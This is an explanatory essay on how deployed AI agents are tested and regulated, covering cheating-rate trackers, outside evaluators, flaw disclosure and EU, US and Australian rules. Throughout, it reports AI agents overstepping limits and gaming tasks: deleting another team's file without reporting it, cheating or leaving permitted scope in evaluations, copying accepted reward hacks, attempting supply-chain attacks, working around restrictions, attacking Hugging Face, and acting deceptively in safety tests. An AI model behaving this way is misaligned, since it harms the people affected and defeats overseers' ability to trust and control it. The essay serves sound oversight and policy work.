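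*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Small gaps between models mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may be no better than Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. But some gaps between models from the same company are large. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, compared with 4.1% for Opus 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. So a shop that switches to another model from the same supplier has good reason to re-test its agent.

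A low cheating rate doesn't imply safety in other respects. Google's newest models were among the strongest on the tracker's test of indirect prompt injection.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, which also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests exactly. According to Faisal, the company pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to developers. It tests each new release and dates its charts. A business should check those dates, because a score from the day of release can't reflect a change the supplier made a month later.

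Fixed scenarios also can't adapt to the agent the way a determined attacker would. In spring 2025, Gray Swan and AISI invited the public to attack agents running on 22 models. Participants made 1.8 million attempts in a month, and 62,000 of them, about 3.4%, succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025).

Government institutes test released models too. AISI checked its cybersecurity evaluations for cheating, meaning breaking a rule or leaving the permitted scope to complete a task. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model tried to cheat at least sometimes, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. A language model labelled the transcripts and may have missed some cases, so AISI treats these rates as lower bounds.

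NIST searched old agent transcripts for cheating, which is closer to an antivirus re-scan. People checked each successful case it reported. But the results are a poor basis for ranking models, because researchers had collected the transcripts for other purposes, and the models and number of runs varied by benchmark.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) illustrates how quickly such figures can become a poor guide. NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of its transcripts from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. When Kouremetis later tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating. The percentages aren't directly comparable, since the first counts all transcripts and the second only successful runs, but that alone can't explain such a large gap. The models Kouremetis tested also cheated in 33.0% of runs under ordinary instructions.

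### From a model's score to a company's agent

Public scores can help the shop choose a model, and if a model gets a poor new score, the shop has good reason to re-test any agent that uses it. But the shop can't tell from these scores how often its own agent will fail, because the agent's instructions and tools differ from the tester's.

In Kouremetis's study, the strictest instructions against cheating reduced it from 33.0% to 8.5% of runs overall, but appeared to increase it in four of the models. The 1,518 runs work out to one for each combination of model, task and set of instructions, so the evidence about any one model is much weaker than the evidence about the average. Still, the shop can't assume that an instruction that helped most models will help its own.

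Other agents can have an even larger effect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When the record of teammates' work was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Rejecting a cheat did little to prevent more cheating, since 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had turned one down. A tracker that tests agents one at a time would miss this effect.

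No public score covers the shop's refund policy either. A model that never cheats on Gray Swan's tasks might still refund a customer after the 30-day limit if a tool returns the wrong date.

### Tests by invitation

Some evaluators get access that isn't for sale. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI tested the model before release with its cybersecurity filters turned off. This showed what the model would attempt if nothing blocked it. Customers use the model with the filters on, so they need a separate test to learn how often an attempt would succeed.

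Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces a closer arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. METR's team gets access similar to an employee's and will publish its own risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment and desks, and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. In the same article, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face says evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

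Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR has disclosed.

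These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. Its work can still be useful, because an evaluator that can't stop a release can publish a fault that the company missed or played down. How much METR can do will depend on whether the company's staff show it evidence that makes the company look bad.

In September 2026 six AI companies made a more general promise by signing a White House accord on what it calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said that outside auditors would examine the companies' systems and that boards would independently review the auditors' reports (quoted in *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*, The Hitavada, 2026). Such an audit might not include any new tests of a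 model, because it could check only whether the company followed its procedures.

### Permission to test and report faults

Suppose a researcher suspects that the refund agent pays anyone who asks four times. The obvious test is to make a false claim on the shop's website, which could be fraud. Permission from the model's developer wouldn't help, because the money belongs to the shop. Malware analysts rarely have this problem, since they can run their copy of a file without using anyone else's systems.

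Even tests that involve no money can break a developer's terms of service, which often forbid attempts to bypass safeguards. The developer can close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue. Since 2022, US federal prosecutors have been instructed not to bring charges under the main computer crime law for good-faith security research. That instruction doesn't bind private companies, and it isn't clear that "security" covers a fault such as sycophancy. In 2024 the US government declined to create a copyright exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI systems.

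*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three remedies. Researchers would use a standard form to report flaws. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover more than security and protect people who follow the rules. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company it might concern, because a trick that works on one model often works on others.

Testers have gained some protection since. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard promise that a company can adopt to protect people who test its AI systems in good faith. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models (2025) offers stronger protection, but only to independent evaluators who have been given access by a developer. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing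 or publishing, as long as the evaluators follow rules on matters such as user data and responsible disclosure. The developer normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days.

The shop could write a similar policy for its own agent. It might let registered testers make false claims of up to £20, require them to return any money within a week, and forbid them from seeking other customers' data. The agent's supplier would need to agree that these tests don't break the terms of service.

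A useful report of an agent flaw also has to contain more than a malware report, in which a hash may be enough to identify the problem. Another organization would need to know the agent's configuration, the steps that caused the failure, how many attempts were made, and how many failed. Without those counts, "The agent paid a bad claim" might describe one failure in 10,000 attempts or nine in ten.

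Developers publish some reports themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data. The company notified the government agencies involved but left names and details out of the report, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Other companies can learn from the report what to look for, but outsiders can't repeat the cases without those details.

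*Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases from three sources, including 18 from its compilers' own evaluations. No agent in these cases took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. This is mildly reassuring, but the collection can't include cases that nobody noticed.

### Whether a pooled service could exist

VirusTotal works because a file is the same file wherever it goes. Anyone who has a matching hash can therefore use the result.

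An exact copy of VirusTotal for refund agents would fail because few businesses would upload their customers' conversations, or instructions that may reveal how they detect fraud, to a service that shares them with competitors. Even careful companies sometimes upload the wrong file. In 2023 a VirusTotal employee accidentally uploaded a list of some of the service's own customers.

It would be more practical for each business to grade its own transcripts. A central service could distribute a rubric for a new kind of failure, and each business could run it on its own archive and return only the counts and a few anonymised cases. Anthropic has tried something similar with its own data. Its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed studies, and Anthropic collected the data and gave them aggregate results.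 The researchers analysed the results independently, but they had to trust Anthropic to collect the data properly.

Pooling counts also has a statistical limit, because the pooled result adds little information about any single agent unless the agents are much alike. Suppose 40 shops each search 3,000 conversations with a perfect grader and find no improper refunds. Each shop can rule out a rate above about 0.1% for its own agent. Together, they can rule out an average rate above 0.0025%. But the average would be 0.0025% even if 39 agents never failed and one failed 0.1% of the time.

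Fraudsters and developers would also want to see the rubrics. Malware authors can test their files against antivirus products before releasing them, and a developer could train a model until it passed the shared graders. The service would have to keep some of the graders private, which is harder when thousands of shops need to run them.

A pooled service could therefore share warnings and tools, but not every shop could safely apply the service's verdict on a model to its own agent.

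### What current rules require

The rules below differ in whom they cover and whether they require monitoring, a new test or only a report:

| Rule | Who it covers | Monitoring after release | New test | Report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers, with some duties for deployers | Required | New assessment after a substantial modification | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days |
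| EU code of practice, models with systemic risk | Developers that sign its safety chapter | Required | Required at trigger points that the developer sets | Model report with updates, and serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of the largest models | No general duty | None on a schedule | With each new or substantially modified model, and critical incidents, usually within 15 days |
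| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of such models | No general duty | None on a schedule | Safety incidents, within 72 hours |
| Australian government AI standard | Government agencies | Required | Periodic, with no set interval | Not part of the monitoring criteria |
| NIST guidance | Anyone who chooses to follow it | Recommended | Recommended | None |

#### The EU AI Act

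The refund agent would probably fall outside the Act's strictest rules. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists customer-service agents that process refunds under the Act's transparency rules, which mainly require telling people they are dealing with AI. Data protection law also applies. The agent could become high-risk if it took part in decisions on credit or insurance.

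If a lender uses such an agent to assess loan applications, the provider will have to collect and analyse data on the agent's performance throughout its life. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. The provider and the lender will each have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, so those logs can be searched for at least that long.

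The provider will need a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Letting the agent read applicants' social media could qualify, but adjustments that the provider had documented in advance would not. For credit decisions, the provider can carry out the new assessment itself, so the rule doesn't guarantee an outside test.

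Drift fits this definition badly, because the agent's behaviour may change even when nobody has knowingly modified anything. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift can't currently meet the Act's requirements. They also point out that the Act regulates the model and the agent separately, often with a different company responsible for each. The loan agent's provider may therefore have to judge whether a model update is a substantial modification while knowing little about what the supplier changed.

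These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as credit and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models already apply. Developers of models that the Act considers to pose systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by following the voluntary code of practice. Signatories agree to monitor their models after release and to run lighter evaluations at trigger points, such as when a set time has passed or when the ways people can use the model change. They must update a model's safety report if something materially undermines it. For their most capable models, they must also update it at least every six months, with some exceptions.

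The code also requires developers to give independent evaluators free access to a model after release, including its reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. A model is exempt if it counts as similarly safe to one the developer has already assessed. The Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and appoint outside experts to do it. This is the closest rule in the table to a compulsory outside re-test, but the Commission may never use it on a given model. Such an evaluation would also cover only the model, so the lender would not learn from it how its own agent treats applicants.

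#### The United States

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and review it every year. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved, though they can comply by stating that they used none.

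New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's law but gives developers less time to report incidents. Neither law requires anyone to repeat earlier tests on an unchanged model or covers a business that only uses a model.

NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends testing systems before deployment and regularly during operation. In March 2026, NIST published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which describes gaps in current methods and creates no duties.

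#### Australian government agencies

Australia has the most direct requirement to re-test, but it applies only to government agencies. The Australian Government's *Statement 38* requires agencies to test AI systems periodically after deployment, have a framework for managing problems, and monitor drift using measures defined in advance. A government addendum requires continuous evaluation of agents, including periodic review and re-validation. Agencies must also test how agents use their tools and memory, and how they handle unexpected inputs.

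The criteria let each agency decide how often to test and don't require an outside tester. An agency could run the same small test once a year and claim to comply, though a reviewer could object because the criteria also require testing with unexpected inputs.

### Whether outside re-tests should be compulsory

The best argument for requiring access by law is that voluntary access lets a company decide how much outsiders see. After the attack on Hugging Face, outside investigators had only six days to study the transcripts OpenAI gave them. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), they focused on 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed agents behaving unexpectedly as early as May. A regulator with legal powers could have asked for the earlier records and taken longer.

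Competition is another reason, because a developer that delays a release for outside tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told Axios that the industry needs agreed rules, enforced uniformly and fairly. Those harmed may also have no contract with the developer and no way to demand a test, as was the case for Hugging Face when another company's agents attacked it.

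Compulsory tests also have drawbacks. Qualified testers are scarce, so a law requiring tests for every agent would mostly produce hurried work by unqualified people. Outside tests can also do damage. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents took unauthorised actions online during a UK safety evaluation. With more testers, this could happen in more places, and more people would have access to models with their safeguards off.

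A compulsory test may also become the only test. If the law specifies 500 standard claims, companies will adjust their agents until the agents pass on those 500, and customers may trust the certificate more than they should. Regulators could reduce this problem by changing the claims and keeping them private, as Gray Swan does.

These objections are much stronger for the refund agent than for the model inside it. A full re-testing programme could cost the shop more than it would save in refunds. Requiring a business like this to keep adequate records, and to open them to an investigator after a serious incident, would be cheaper and probably more useful.

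The few companies that develop the most capable models can afford the tests, and one fault in such a model can affect thousands of businesses at once. It is reasonable to require periodic outside re-tests of these models, provided that the testers choose the conditions and can publish what they find. It is harder to decide how often to require them, because nobody has systematically counted how many serious faults outsiders find in models that have passed their developers' own tests. Regulators could start by requiring developers to publish that number.
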